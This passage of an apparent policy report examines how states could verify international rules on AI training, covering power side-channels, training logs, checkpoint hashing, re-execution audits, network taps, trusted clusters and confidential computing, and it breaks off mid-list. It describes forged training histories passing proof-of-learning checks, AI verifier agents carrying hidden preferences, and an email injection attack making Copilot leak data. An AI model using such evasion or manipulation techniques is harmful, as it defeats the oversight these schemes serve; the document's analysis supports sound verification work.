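Power readings taken at a high rate can reveal much of a network's design. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021), Maia, Xiao and colleagues placed a three-dollar magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. From 47,000 readings a second, their program recovered the exact sequence of layers for 40 of 64 unseen test networks, and estimated settings within the layers, such as their sizes, with 96 to 97% accuracy. The signal depended on the kind of operation and hardly at all on the numbers involved, so it did not reveal the weights.

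Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, did something similar from up to six metres away, using a radio antenna instead of a sensor on the cable. The method also worked through a wall. With the signal reduced to 10,000 readings a second, their program correctly identified the type of layer 97.6% of the time and the settings within layers 94.0% of the time. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might give verifiers the missing clock speed, but the same antenna could also pick up the design of the model.

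Both teams recorded inference on single GPUs, mostly with small networks. A frontier model training on thousands of chips would be much harder to reconstruct. Even so, the teams' signals were about as detailed as the slowest recordings Gargiulo and Kulp tested, so an operator would have good reason to refuse to share such recordings. Filtering out frequencies above 200 Hz might help, since the steps of training differ most below that. But no one has shown that the filtered record would still identify training, or that it would hide the model's design.

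A facility meter that takes a few readings a second shows how long each iteration lasts, but not individual layers. From that length, a rival can estimate how much computation an iteration takes. For example, if a site has 10,000 chips, each averaging 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, and an iteration lasts one second, then each iteration takes 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations.

In a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token (a word or part of a word), training takes about six operations per weight per token. If *N* is the number of weights and *B* the number of tokens in a batch,

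6*NB* = 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so *NB* ≈ 6.7 × 10<sup>17</sup>

This fixes the product of the number of weights and the batch size, but not either number separately. A model with 100 billion weights would have batches of 6.7 million tokens, and one with a trillion weights would have batches of 670,000 tokens.

The length of the run can narrow this down. Thirty days at the same rate come to about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the rival assumes 20 tokens of training text per weight, a well-known rule of thumb, the estimate is about 290 billion weights and batches of about 2.3 million tokens. Many developers depart from that rule, and the rival also has to guess how efficiently the chips run. A verifier could not accuse anyone based on such guesses, but an intelligence agency might find them useful.

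### What Europe collects and what it publishes

The European Union already requires datacenters to report their energy use, though in far less detail. The rule applies to sites whose computing equipment demands at least 500 kilowatts of power, according to Publicnow (2024). Operators report once a year, according to the European Data Centre Association's *Energy Efficiency Directive*. They describe the site, its energy use and sustainability, its computing equipment and its data traffic. The EU uses these reports to calculate four indicators, covering energy efficiency, water use, reuse of waste heat and renewable energy.

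The public sees very little of the data that each site submits. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) explains that the European Commission and the member states must keep each site's submissions confidential, and that the Commission may release certain figures only as totals for a country or for the whole EU. The Commission justified this in its 2024 regulation by citing laws that protect trade and business secrets. The industry association EUDCA has noted a tension with the directive behind the regulation, which would allow some information about individual sites to become public. In July 2025 the Commission published an analysis of the 2024 reports, and it runs an online dashboard of the combined data.

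In March 2026 the European Commission published a draft rating scheme, *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026), and invited comments until 23 April. It had not yet adopted the scheme, which would introduce a simplified label for datacenters. In *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), Uptime Institute expects most operators to find the label acceptable, but objects that it leaves out the efficiency of the computing equipment.

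None of this would help to verify a rule about training, because an annual total combines more than 31 million one-second cycles and doesn't show any of them individually. A treaty that relied on facility power would have to require several readings a second and require operators to let a rival state see them. By comparison, the EU does not publish even one energy figure a year for each site.

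## Training logs and model checkpoints

A power meter can show that a site is probably training a model, but not which model, on what data or by what method. The operator already keeps files that contain this information, because developers need them to find faults and restart a run after a crash.

### The log is the operator's own account

A training log has an entry for every step of a run, or every few steps. Each entry records the time, the loss (a measure of the model's error on the latest batch of examples) and the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. Other files hold the remaining settings, the version of the code and the order in which the model saw its data. The log also shows where the run failed and restarted. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that the main phase of training their 32-billion-weight model took about 44 days,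 including every restart after a crash.

Training logs are small enough that any government could store those from every large training run in the world. A log that records ten numbers at each of a million steps would fill about 40 megabytes.

A training log contains whatever the operator's program writes to it, and nothing forces that program to report the true loss. A seismometer, by contrast, responds to ground motion whether or not its host wants it to. Anyone can invent a plausible loss curve with a few crashes, and a recipient who has only the log cannot tell it from a real one. Signing the log does little to solve this when the operator who produced it is the party under suspicion.

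Outside measurements can test parts of a training log. If the log shows 0.9 steps a second and a crash at noon, the site's power trace should contain a 0.9 Hz cycle that stops at noon. A match would support the timing, but no power meter can show whether the batches contained the declared texts. A truthful log also has commercial value, because its settings and data mixture may come from months of expensive experiments.

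### Sharing a checkpoint means sharing the model

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one moment of training. Continuing the run exactly requires more than the weights, so the checkpoints in *LoopTitan* (2026) also hold the state of the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the state of every process's random-number generator and the current position in the data. In a test with 16 parallel processes, the researchers ran four steps, resumed from the checkpoint and ran four more. The final weights were all identical to those from eight uninterrupted steps.

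A model checkpoint allows more independent analysis than any other record of AI work. An outsider who has one, along with the code and data, can repeat the next stretch of training and compare the result with the next checkpoint. The outsider can also ask the model any question or test it for abilities that no treaty mentions.

The final checkpoint is the finished product, so anyone who receives it can run the model, adapt it to military uses or retrain it to ignore its safety rules. An earlier checkpoint gives away less, although the recipient could finish the training.

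Weights also contain some information about the data used to train them. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) took a model's weights from before and after a final stage of training and searched a large public collection for the texts that best matched the change. They then trained a model on those texts to test how well the texts could replace the original data.

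In sorting news articles by subject, a model trained on randomly chosen texts was right 65% of the time, compared with 80% for one trained on the selected texts and 88% for one trained on the real data. The method closed about two thirds of the gap between random and real data. On a set of web documents, it reduced perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data. It did this without knowing any of the true training texts.

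These results concern a short final stage of training, and the method finds useful substitutes for the original texts, not the texts themselves. Still, it works on pairs of checkpoints, and a full record of a training run is a long series of such pairs. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) also cites evidence that language models retain a rough trace of the order of their training data.

### Runs with nothing to hide

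Some developers publish their data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints. Ai2, an American nonprofit research institute, did so for Olmo 3 and, on 30 November 2026, for five smaller models. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports 1,707 intermediate checkpoints, most of them 1,000 steps apart, and the *Olmicro* collection includes the full training state needed to resume a run. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *SwaFlow* (2026) describe similar releases by other groups. The SwaFlow release includes 386 full training states and the order of the data.

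Outsiders have used these files in ways their publishers did not plan. Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, investigated a stage of Olmo 3's training in which the model learned from pairs of better and worse answers. That stage had improved the model overall but also made it more willing to help with harmful requests. According to Ai2, Goodfire traced part of the problem to individual pairs in which the "better" answer complied with such a request. It then changed the data and measured whether the problem shrank. With the same method, Goodfire also found that the model had become newly willing to write a certain kind of fan fiction. Nobody had thought to test for this, so a verifier who received only the results of agreed tests would not have discovered it.

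*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) compared the published files of an earlier Olmo generation. One main file matched two checkpoints whose names placed them in different stages of training, which suggests that at least one name was wrong. If this was a mistake, it was probably innocent, but an outsider could notice it only with the complete files. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) used about 20 checkpoints from each of several open models to study the order in which skills appear.

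An outsider can repeat all of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for the smallest models. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on eight GPUs.

This resembles how seismologists use shared waveforms, but the comparison has limits. The main phase of training for the 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far fewer than the largest training runs of its time. Its developers also wanted others to have the model, so nobody had a reason to forge the files. These releases therefore show what complete records make possible when developers cooperate, but they offer little evidence about detecting cheating.

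### A 32-byte substitute for two terabytes

An operator that will not share a checkpoint can still commit to it by publishing its hash. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number, commonly 32 bytes long. If one bit of the file changes, the hash changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, about 60 billion times the size of its hash. The hashes of all 1,707 Olmicro checkpoints would fit in 55 kilobytes.

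A rival who sees the hash cannot recover the weights from it. But a rival could guess the contents of a short file, such as a list of settings, by hashing many likely lists and looking for a match. The operator can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

An operator can also commit to many files at once by hashing their hashes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash remains. With 1,024 checkpoints, the operator can later prove that a particular checkpoint was among them by revealing it and ten other hashes, without revealing the other checkpoints. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, use this kind of hash tree to check training that a customer has paid another company to do. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working system that records hashes and signatures during the training of small models, so that anyone can detect later changes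 to the files.

A hash supports no analysis, however, until someone opens the file. A government that held only the hashes of checkpoints could not calculate the size of any model or learn anything about its data. It would know only that the operator could no longer replace those files without detection. Commitments are useful because they fix the evidence before the operator knows which parts an inspector will ask to see.

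### Shavit's scheme

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combined hashes, stored files and inspections into a plan for verifying rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla was a language model.) The plan has five steps:

1. At random moments, the firmware on each chip briefly pauses the work and copies the part of the model in that chip's memory to the operator's storage. It hashes the copy and keeps the hash on the chip, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
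2. For every run, the operator keeps a training transcript, consisting of the code and settings, the data in order and a series of checkpoints. The verifier receives only hashes of these files.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random. They confirm the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes.
4. The operator has to supply a transcript that accounts for each hash. The verifier picks segments of it, and a computer that both sides trust re-executes them. It loads one checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the stored weights.
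5. If the transcript passes, the same computer tests whether the run obeyed the rules, for example by examining a sample of the data or measuring what the finished model can do.

The number of inspections depends on the share of chips that took part in the run. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s, an NVIDIA datacenter chip, and secretly spends a year on a run of 1.27 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The run needs about 4,000 of the chips, or 4%. If each chip saves a hash once every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will have saved at least one within a month. A random inspection therefore finds evidence with probability 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038, and 60 inspections over the year find some with probability

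1 − (1 − 0.038)<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.90

Smaller runs are much harder to find. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, at the same site would take about 24,000 inspections a year. For runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips, which was five times the world's stock at the time. The IAEA then had about 280 inspectors.

Some chips do other work, such as climate modelling. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to distinguish this work from training and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt. The plan's guarantee therefore covers only the chips that the operator allows the verifier to monitor. Telemetry classifiers developed since then might reduce the number of exemptions.

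Under this scheme, a state chooses which chips and segments to check, but it receives only hashes and a pass or fail result, never the transcript. The state gains one advantage over ordinary inspections because the operator commits to its transcript before learning how the verifier will test it. Shavit suggests that verifiers could therefore keep a private collection of tests. A state with a better method five years later could use it only if the operator had kept the files and opened them again.

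### How many segments to check

Re-executing a whole run would cost as much as the run itself, so the verifier has to work with a sample. If a fraction *q* of the segments is false and the verifier checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 1% of the segments are false, a verifier that checks 300 at random has a 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If only 0.1% are false, the verifier has to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

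The necessary sample hardly depends on the total number of segments. It is therefore cheaper to divide a run into many short segments, but each one needs its own checkpoint. For a model with two-terabyte checkpoints, the two costs compare as follows:

| Segments in the run | Share of the training repeated by checking 300 | Storage for the checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30% | 2 petabytes |
| 10,000 | 3% | 20 petabytes |
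| 100,000 | 0.3% | 200 petabytes |

The storage figures are too low in practice because they cover only the weights, not the optimizer state. In their experiments, Su and colleagues kept evidence once every 2,000 steps instead of at every step. This reduced storage almost 2,000-fold, but each check then had to repeat 2,000 steps.

Sampling is unlikely to catch small violations. If one segment in 100,000 is false, 300 checks have a 0.3% chance of finding it. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, accept that any practical check will almost certainly miss a false claim about a few data points. That may be tolerable when enforcing a cap on computation, but it is a serious weakness when enforcing a ban on a particular kind of data.

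### An honest rerun gives slightly different numbers

The calculation above assumes that a true segment always passes. In practice, rerunning a true segment rarely reproduces the stored weights exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. Suppose a machine keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first and then adds 100, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the small differences grow as training continues.

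The exact match in the *LoopTitan* test shows that repeatable training is possible, at least over eight steps. But making different kinds of chips produce results that match in every digit slows them down.

Rounding also limits what hashes can do. Two sets of weights that differ in one digit have unrelated hashes, so a verifier cannot use hashes to tell a near miss from a forgery. Someone has to compare the weights themselves. Choi and colleagues measure the difference relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

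error = ‖*Ŵ* − *W*<sub>1</sub>‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ* − *W*<sub>0</sub>‖ + ‖*W*<sub>1</sub> − *W*<sub>0</sub>‖)

Here *W*<sub>0</sub> is the starting checkpoint, *W*<sub>1</sub> the declared result and *Ŵ* the result of the rerun, and the double bars stand for distance. If both results lie 10 units from the start and 0.2 units from each other, the error is 2%. The verifier accepts the segment if the error is below an agreed limit. Raising the limit reduces false accusations but makes forgery easier.

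Su and colleagues measured how often their test rejects honest work. The test compares gradients (the corrections calculated at each step) instead of weights. They set its limits on one group of chips and tasks, then applied it to others, where it rejected 0.055% of honest work on average and 1.1% in the worst case. If these rates apply to each segment, 300 checks would produce at least one false rejection in about 15% of honest runs at the average rate and about 96% at the worst-case rate. An honest run at the worst-case rate would look much like one in which 1% of the segments were false.

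At the average rate, a verifier could reasonably wait for a second rejection before accusing anyone. Only about 1% of honest runs would then fail, but the chance of catching an operator who submits 1% false segments would fall from 95% to about 82%. These figures make sense only if both sides agree on the hardware, software and limits before the run begins.

### A series of broken tests

Re-execution began as a way to settle disputes over who owns a model. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which a model's owner keeps its checkpoints and training data so that a judge can rerun chosen segments of the training. A thief who had only the final weights would find it hard to produce such a history. Within about a year, other researchers showed that forged histories could pass this check.

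A treaty needs something stronger than proof-of-learning, which only has to resist forgers who use less computation than the original training took. A state might be willing to use more. Unlike a thief, the operator also knows the true history of its model.

Choi and colleagues designed proof-of-training-data for this harder case. They require the operator to fix the random starting weights and the order of the data in advance. They also measure how much the model has memorized any given text by subtracting its loss on that text from its average loss on texts it never trained on. The difference jumps just after the model trains on the text and then fades, so the jump should appear in the checkpoint that follows the text's place in the declared order.

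This test needs only a small sample of the data, and the checks can add as little as 1.3% to the original run's computation. In experiments, the full set of checks caught every published attack on proof-of-learning, but the researchers warned that their methods were "not provably robust".

Later work confirmed the warning. Su and colleagues tried a new attack on proof-of-learning, proof-of-training-data and a third method, and each method failed in at least one setting. Liu and Sharma found that the memory test often misses undeclared data. The test can show that a model was trained on the declared texts, but not that it was trained only on them.

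Both teams offer replacements. In Su and colleagues' experiments, no attack evaded the gradient comparison, and the system increased computation by 14.3%. But they did not consider direct attacks on the optimizer's state, and their design assumes that most members of the checking committee are honest.

Liu and Sharma's system makes a short fingerprint of the weights at every step and repeats about 1% of the steps during training, so it doesn't need to store a huge series of checkpoints. For a model with two billion weights, it made training take at most 19% longer. It caught added, removed and substituted data almost every time once the amount was large enough to affect the model. But the program that signs the record runs on the operator's own machine, and the practical version assumes that the operator cannot alter or imitate it. A company may accept that assumption when it deals with a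 customer, but a government would have less reason to accept it when dealing with a rival state that has a large hacking agency.

Both teams' results are encouraging, but proof-of-training-data also caught every attack known when it was introduced. According to Baker and colleagues, detecting code and data designed to pass re-execution falsely is still an open problem.

In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task. Those attempts become the training data, so an operator cannot commit to the data before the run starts. Shavit saw no obvious way to extend advance commitments to such training. The final stages of Olmo 3's training included reinforcement learning.

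### Other runs on the same chips

A perfect transcript describes only its own run. Shavit notes that a company could publish hashed transcripts of its large runs and still not prove that it had trained no other models. *SciCheck* (2026) has researchers fix a full plan for a run before training, then re-executes random segments, but it does not check the experiments that led to the plan.

To rule out other runs, Scher and Thiergart, like Baker and colleagues, would check that the declared work leaves too few chip-hours for a violation. The published figures for Olmo 3 show how hard this is even with an honest operator. The main phase took 9.5 days on 512 H100s and 35 days on 1,024, or about 40,700 chip-days. The usual estimate of six operations per weight per token gives

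6 × (32 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (5.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 1.06 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations

At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, the chips could have done about 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in that time, so on average they ran at 30% of their peak. A verifier who expected 50% would have calculated that the run needed only 24,400 chip-days. The other 16,300 chip-days would have been enough to train a second model with two thirds as much computation. Ettinger and colleagues explain that crashes and other engineering problems kept the chips from running at full speed, and there is no reason to doubt them. But a rival government verifying such a run would have to rely on the operator's log for that explanation, unless it had its own record of when the chips had stopped.

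## Filters that both sides control

Operators are least willing to hand over the records from which an outsider could learn the most about a training run. These records could stay in the operator's building, where a device or institution that both governments accept would read them and release only an answer. Arms control has three precedents for this arrangement.

### Three precedents

A nuclear warhead gives off gamma rays and neutrons. Measuring these in detail can confirm that an object contains plutonium, but it can also reveal parts of the weapon's design. An information barrier is equipment that processes secret measurements like these and displays only an agreed answer. The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on one between 1996 and 2002, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. It was meant to check whether a closed container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was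 weapons grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed amount. Red or green lights would show the results. Britain and Norway later designed and built a simpler barrier, but no treaty in force relies on an information barrier to count warheads.

The electronics are a large part of the difficulty. Cankaya writes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that three decades of work have produced nothing both sides could trust except extremely simple chips. In this working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, Cankaya also quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

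Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carry an instrument that separates a sample into its components and records a characteristic pattern for each. Because those patterns could reveal a trade secret at an ordinary chemical plant, the inspectors can run the software in a "blinded" mode, which compares each pattern with a library of chemicals relevant to the Chemical Weapons Convention and shows only the matches. This mode doesn't show a compound that is missing from the library, even if an expert would find its pattern suspicious. But the sample still exists, and the Convention allows inspectors to send samples to designated off-site laboratories if necessary.

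The IAEA's filter is its inspectors, who check a state's nuclear accounts, take samples and review recordings from the agency's cameras. The standard safeguards agreement, INFCIRC/153, requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and generally forbids it to pass what it learns to other states. Each year the agency reports conclusions, for example that a state's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. A government that doubts a conclusion can turn to its own intelligence services. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

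### Taps on the cables

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. Baker and colleagues describe taps that sit between servers, or even between individual chips, and log a random sample of the traffic, including the small programs, called kernels, that tell the chips what to compute. The taps can't keep everything, because a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte disk in ten seconds. Computers that both sides have secured then rerun some of the kernels, compare the traffic with the operator's declarations, and send only the outcome off the site.

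Both governments would have to agree on one design, as simple as possible and open to inspection. The operator's side would oversee manufacturing and take apart a random sample of finished devices, and the verifier would choose suppliers it trusts. The other precautions against spying and tampering would be much like those for power meters.

The largest gap is in the analysis, because nobody can yet use a cluster's traffic to show that the cluster ran the declared work and nothing else. An analyst might predict the traffic from the declared code, or reconstruct the code from the traffic, but Baker and colleagues classify the problem as unsolved. Placing the taps is also difficult. The fastest links are proprietary or sit in the same package as the chip, so tapping them would require redesigned hardware, while taps farther out capture less.

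Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping the edge of the datacenter instead, where its network meets the outside world. Their gateway needs no processor that both sides trust. It works in four steps:

1. The gateway evens out the timing of the data and rewrites parts of the network headers, so that neither side can use them to carry hidden messages. Where this requires random numbers, the two sides generate them jointly, and neither can choose the result.
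2. A processor that the verifier trusts hashes the contents and sends only the hashes out of the building, through an optical fibre.
3. A passive splitter, in its simplest form two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the verifier. The operator computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and can see whether anything else has left.
4. The operator stores the contents. The verifier can later pick any hash, and the operator must then supply the matching contents to a secure facility for checking.

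Both sides can examine a fused fibre under a microscope, but a modern processor is far too complex to check that way. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their paper, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps at the edge would add less than 0.01% to the upfront cost of a datacenter, and that taps on the internal optical links would add roughly 0.2 to 1.5%, even if they only sampled the traffic. Similar equipment already copies and timestamps the traffic of the German stock exchange.

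The operator would also need a lot of storage. Chatbot services often send their answers one token at a time, with about 200 bytes of formatting around each token. A service that produced a trillion tokens a day would have to store about 200 terabytes for every day the agreement covered.

An edge tap can't record what happens inside the building. If guards and sensors ensure that there is no other connection, the tap makes it hard to get the results of undeclared work out. It suits inference better than training, because a few hundred chips can answer users on their own, and the questions and answers cross the tap as text. In training, the chips constantly exchange results with one another, so the verifier would have to treat the whole training cluster as one unit or tap its much faster internal links.

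Cankaya and colleagues say that their device captures "raw evidence of computation". The operator keeps a full record, but the verifier receives only hashes, which are not raw data for a rival state. All the analysis must happen in the secure facility.

### A cluster in a locked room

Baker and colleagues call such a facility a trusted cluster. The verifier supplies and runs the computers in an inner room. The operator controls an outer room around it, where it monitors every communication line, blocks radio signals and makes sure staff don't carry data out. Model weights, training data and code go in, and a small answer such as "pass" or "fail" comes out.

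Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, would combine a mutually verified datacenter of this kind with single-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary datacenters. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that a treaty might have to cover secret military uses, they judge that rules about datacenter computing could not be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Much of the necessary equipment does not exist yet.

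Cankaya's working paper describes such a facility as three small clusters in the operator's datacenter, cut off from all other networks. The operator trusts one cluster, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. The verifier uses a one-way link to send in the hashes it wants to check, and the operator supplies the corresponding files. Each cluster checks that the files match the hashes, reruns the declared work and tests whether that work followed the rules. The clusters then compare their verdicts and release one only if they agree.

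The two sides need rules for handling failed checks. A cluster could fail on purpose, and each deliberate failure could pass one bit of secret information to the verifier, so the two sides would have to agree in advance on how many failures to tolerate. A rerun that doesn't match the operator's claim is also hard to interpret, because the cause might be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. Cankaya wants an agreed procedure for attributing the mismatch to either error or malice, but leaves its design to others. This is a serious omission, because a government that finds a mismatch would have to decide whether to accuse its rival based on evidence that its own analysts had not seen.

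The clusters may also need the same chips as the operator. Rerunning work on the same chips can show how much energy it should have taken, for example. Kimpson and colleagues found that energy use measured on one A100 matched that of three others of the same model to within a few per cent. But a verifier may not trust the company that makes the operator's chips. Cankaya therefore proposes hiding the expected answer from those chips. A small computer that the verifier trusts sends the inputs to a fast, untrusted machine, then compares the result with the operator's claim. The untrusted machine never receives the claim, so it has to do the computation to pass.

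Researchers have begun to test parts of this process between companies. *ReplayAudit* (November 2026) covers paid fine-tuning, in which a provider trains an existing model further for a customer. The provider seals its records before anyone chooses which steps an auditor will rerun. In the full design, that choice depends on a public beacon, a source of random numbers that everyone can see and nobody can predict. The version that the researchers measured left out the proofs that the training examples came from the declared dataset, and it used a local random-number generator instead of the beacon. A customer might accept a local generator, but a rival state would have to trust whoever controlled it.

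### Confidential Computing

Confidential Computing runs the filter inside a chip. Each party sends encrypted data that only an approved program on particular hardware can unlock, and both can examine the program beforehand. The chip is supposed to run the program without revealing the data to anyone, including the machine's owner, and then sign the result. An operator could supply a model this way and a verifier could supply secret test questions, and only the score would be released. The UK AI Security Institute has used the technology in a pilot of confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

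Businesses already use the technology. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites a survey in which 18% of organizations had it in production and another 57% were testing it. Large AI services offer much less protection. According to *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Amazon and Google sell protected machines but don't extend the protection to the models they serve through their main AI platforms. Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such service. The paper estimates that, if required to offer this protection, companies could do so within two or three years by adapting existing technology.

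For a treaty, the main weakness of Confidential Computing is that the chip vendor builds the protection. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026) describes the technology as fast but dependent on trust in the vendor and on how well the protection works. Baker and colleagues give reasons to doubt the protection. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security component. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's technologies for Confidential Computing and related security functions. Security academics also told Baker and colleagues that chip companies rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

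Manufacturers can fix some faults with a software update, but usually not hardware faults. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. MIRI's *Summary*, a March 2026 digest of Scher and Thiergart's report, predicts that simple versions of confidential testing will become available soon but repeats their doubts about the security of existing chips.

Even on a perfectly secure chip, software would still have to distinguish a model's weights from data among the numbers passing through the chip, even if the operator had tried to obscure the difference. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could store a count of the records it has signed, to reveal whether any are missing.

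### What each side still has to trust

Two governments that build a filter together still have to trust it, because neither can check how it handled a particular record. The filter could leak the operator's data or give the verifier a false answer.

Both depend on the supply of hardware. Researchers have altered a chip during manufacture without adding components or changing its layout, and Cankaya considers such a change nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Cankaya and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey of chip-checking methods, which found that no method gives enough assurance on its own against a highly capable opponent. Their designs reduce this problem considerably, since each government relies on its own processors and inspects only the glass fibres and other simple parts they share. But each government still has to secure its own machines against the other's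 hackers.

Both sides also depend on the approved code being correct, because if it contains a mistake, all three clusters may run it faithfully and agree on the wrong answer. An operator who can read the verifier's tests can prepare for them, but if the tests are secret, the operator has to worry about what they extract. Baker and colleagues would let the verifier keep its tests secret but limit their output to a few bits, and a program approved by both sides would block direct access to the weights.

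Physical protection matters as much as software. Cankaya assumes that cameras, sensors or guards will watch the equipment for as long as it operates, and doubts that seals alone can stop a capable state in the near future, if ever. The people who guard and inspect the equipment are therefore part of the filter.

The strongest reason to want the records themselves is that a filter restricts the questions a government can ask. The chemical inspectors' instrument, for example, can only find what is in its library. Cankaya's design is less restrictive, because the verifier could bring new software years later and have the clusters run it on old files, if the operator still had them. A government could then test a suspicion that came from elsewhere, perhaps from a power trace or an informant. It still could not browse the records, which is how Goodfire's researchers found behaviour in Olmo 3 that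 nobody had thought to test for. And if both sides have to approve each new program, the operator learns what the verifier suspects and can refuse to run the program.

### Is a device easier to trust than an agency?

Supporters of joint devices can answer that a device requires much less trust than an inspector or an agency. An inspector may take a bribe or remember a secret for decades, and an agency's leaders can come under political pressure. Engineers can take a device apart and test it on known cases, and they can make several copies and choose at random which one to use.

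The arithmetic of random choice looks good. Suppose one side supplies ten copies, and the other picks one to use and takes the other nine apart. If the supplier has altered a single copy, it has a 10% chance of ending up in use. If the supplier has altered all ten, the inspectors have nine chances to notice. If each inspection has an independent 50% chance of finding the alteration, all nine will miss it with probability

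0.5<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.002, or 0.2%

If each of the nine inspections has only a 1% chance of finding a hidden alteration, the probability that they all miss it is 0.99<sup>9</sup>, or about 91%. The inspections are unlikely to be independent, because if a microscope can't show the alteration in one inspection, it probably won't in the other eight. Random choice works well against tampering with individual copies but does little against a hidden fault in the shared design.

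The reply is therefore convincing for simple equipment. If two governments had both examined a fibre splitter, they could reasonably trust it more than they would trust an official. The reply is much less convincing for a cluster that has to load a frontier model, rerun its training and check whether the result complies with a rule. Simplifying the device also makes it less useful for finding anything unexpected.

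Unlike a device, an agency can ask for an explanation, notice that an answer is odd and decide to look somewhere else. Baker and colleagues expect operators to find a third party easier to trust than a rival state, but note that a third party might take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services.

### An AI system as the reader

MIRI's summary suggests that AI could classify a datacenter's work or test a model without leaking sensitive data. Baker and colleagues compare fixed tests, human auditors and AI agents. Fixed tests require someone to foresee every question. Human auditors can follow up on what they find, but they remember what they have seen, so the operator might insist on isolating them from the outside world. AI agents can also follow up, and the facility's operators can erase their memory afterwards.

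An AI reader changes the argument about new hypotheses, because it could go through a complete training log, notice something strange and design a test for it without any person in the rival state seeing the log. The Claude model that objected to one of Anthropic's redactions is a small example of the benefit, but Anthropic supplied that reviewer and decided to publish its criticisms. A rival government would not want the operator to control either the choice of reviewer or the release of its criticisms.

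In 2025 Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when AI agents would be capable and reliable enough for this work. Agents have become much more capable since then, but it is still difficult to know whether one is loyal. Engineers can't read a large model's weights line by line, as they can a short program, so a state that trained an agent might have given it a hidden preference. Cross-checking by several clusters would not reveal that preference if they all ran the same model.

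The operator also writes many of the records that the reader examines, and text can manipulate an AI system. Forough and colleagues describe a 2025 attack in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data unnoticed. Such an attack would have trouble getting secrets out of a sealed room, but it might still change the verdict.

Each government could instead send in its own AI reader to study the same full records. This would come closer to independent analysis than any other arrangement in which the records stay secret. It would work well if the readers agreed, but if only one reported a violation, someone would have to find out why. A one-word verdict would not explain the disagreement, and the other government would have no reason to trust it. A detailed explanation might contain the very secrets that the room was built to protect. To resolve the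 disagreement, the governments could let the readers question each other inside the room, or agree to release a short passage from the records.

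## Cryptographic proofs in place of an intermediary

The operator could also keep its records and use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement about hidden data is true, which reveals nothing else about the data. The operator would process the records itself, publish a summary, and attach a proof that it had computed the summary correctly from records it had committed to earlier. Every government could check the proof on its own computers, with software its own staff had written.

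### A household bill without the readings

Electricity suppliers faced a smaller version of this problem when they began to install smart meters. Frequent readings let a supplier charge more at busy hours, but they also show when people are at home, when they eat and even whether they are fasting. Privacy concerns had already stalled compulsory smart meters in the Netherlands when Rial and Danezis (2010), in *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering*, proposed a system that keeps the detailed readings from the supplier. It has four steps:

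1. The supplier sends the household a signed price list.
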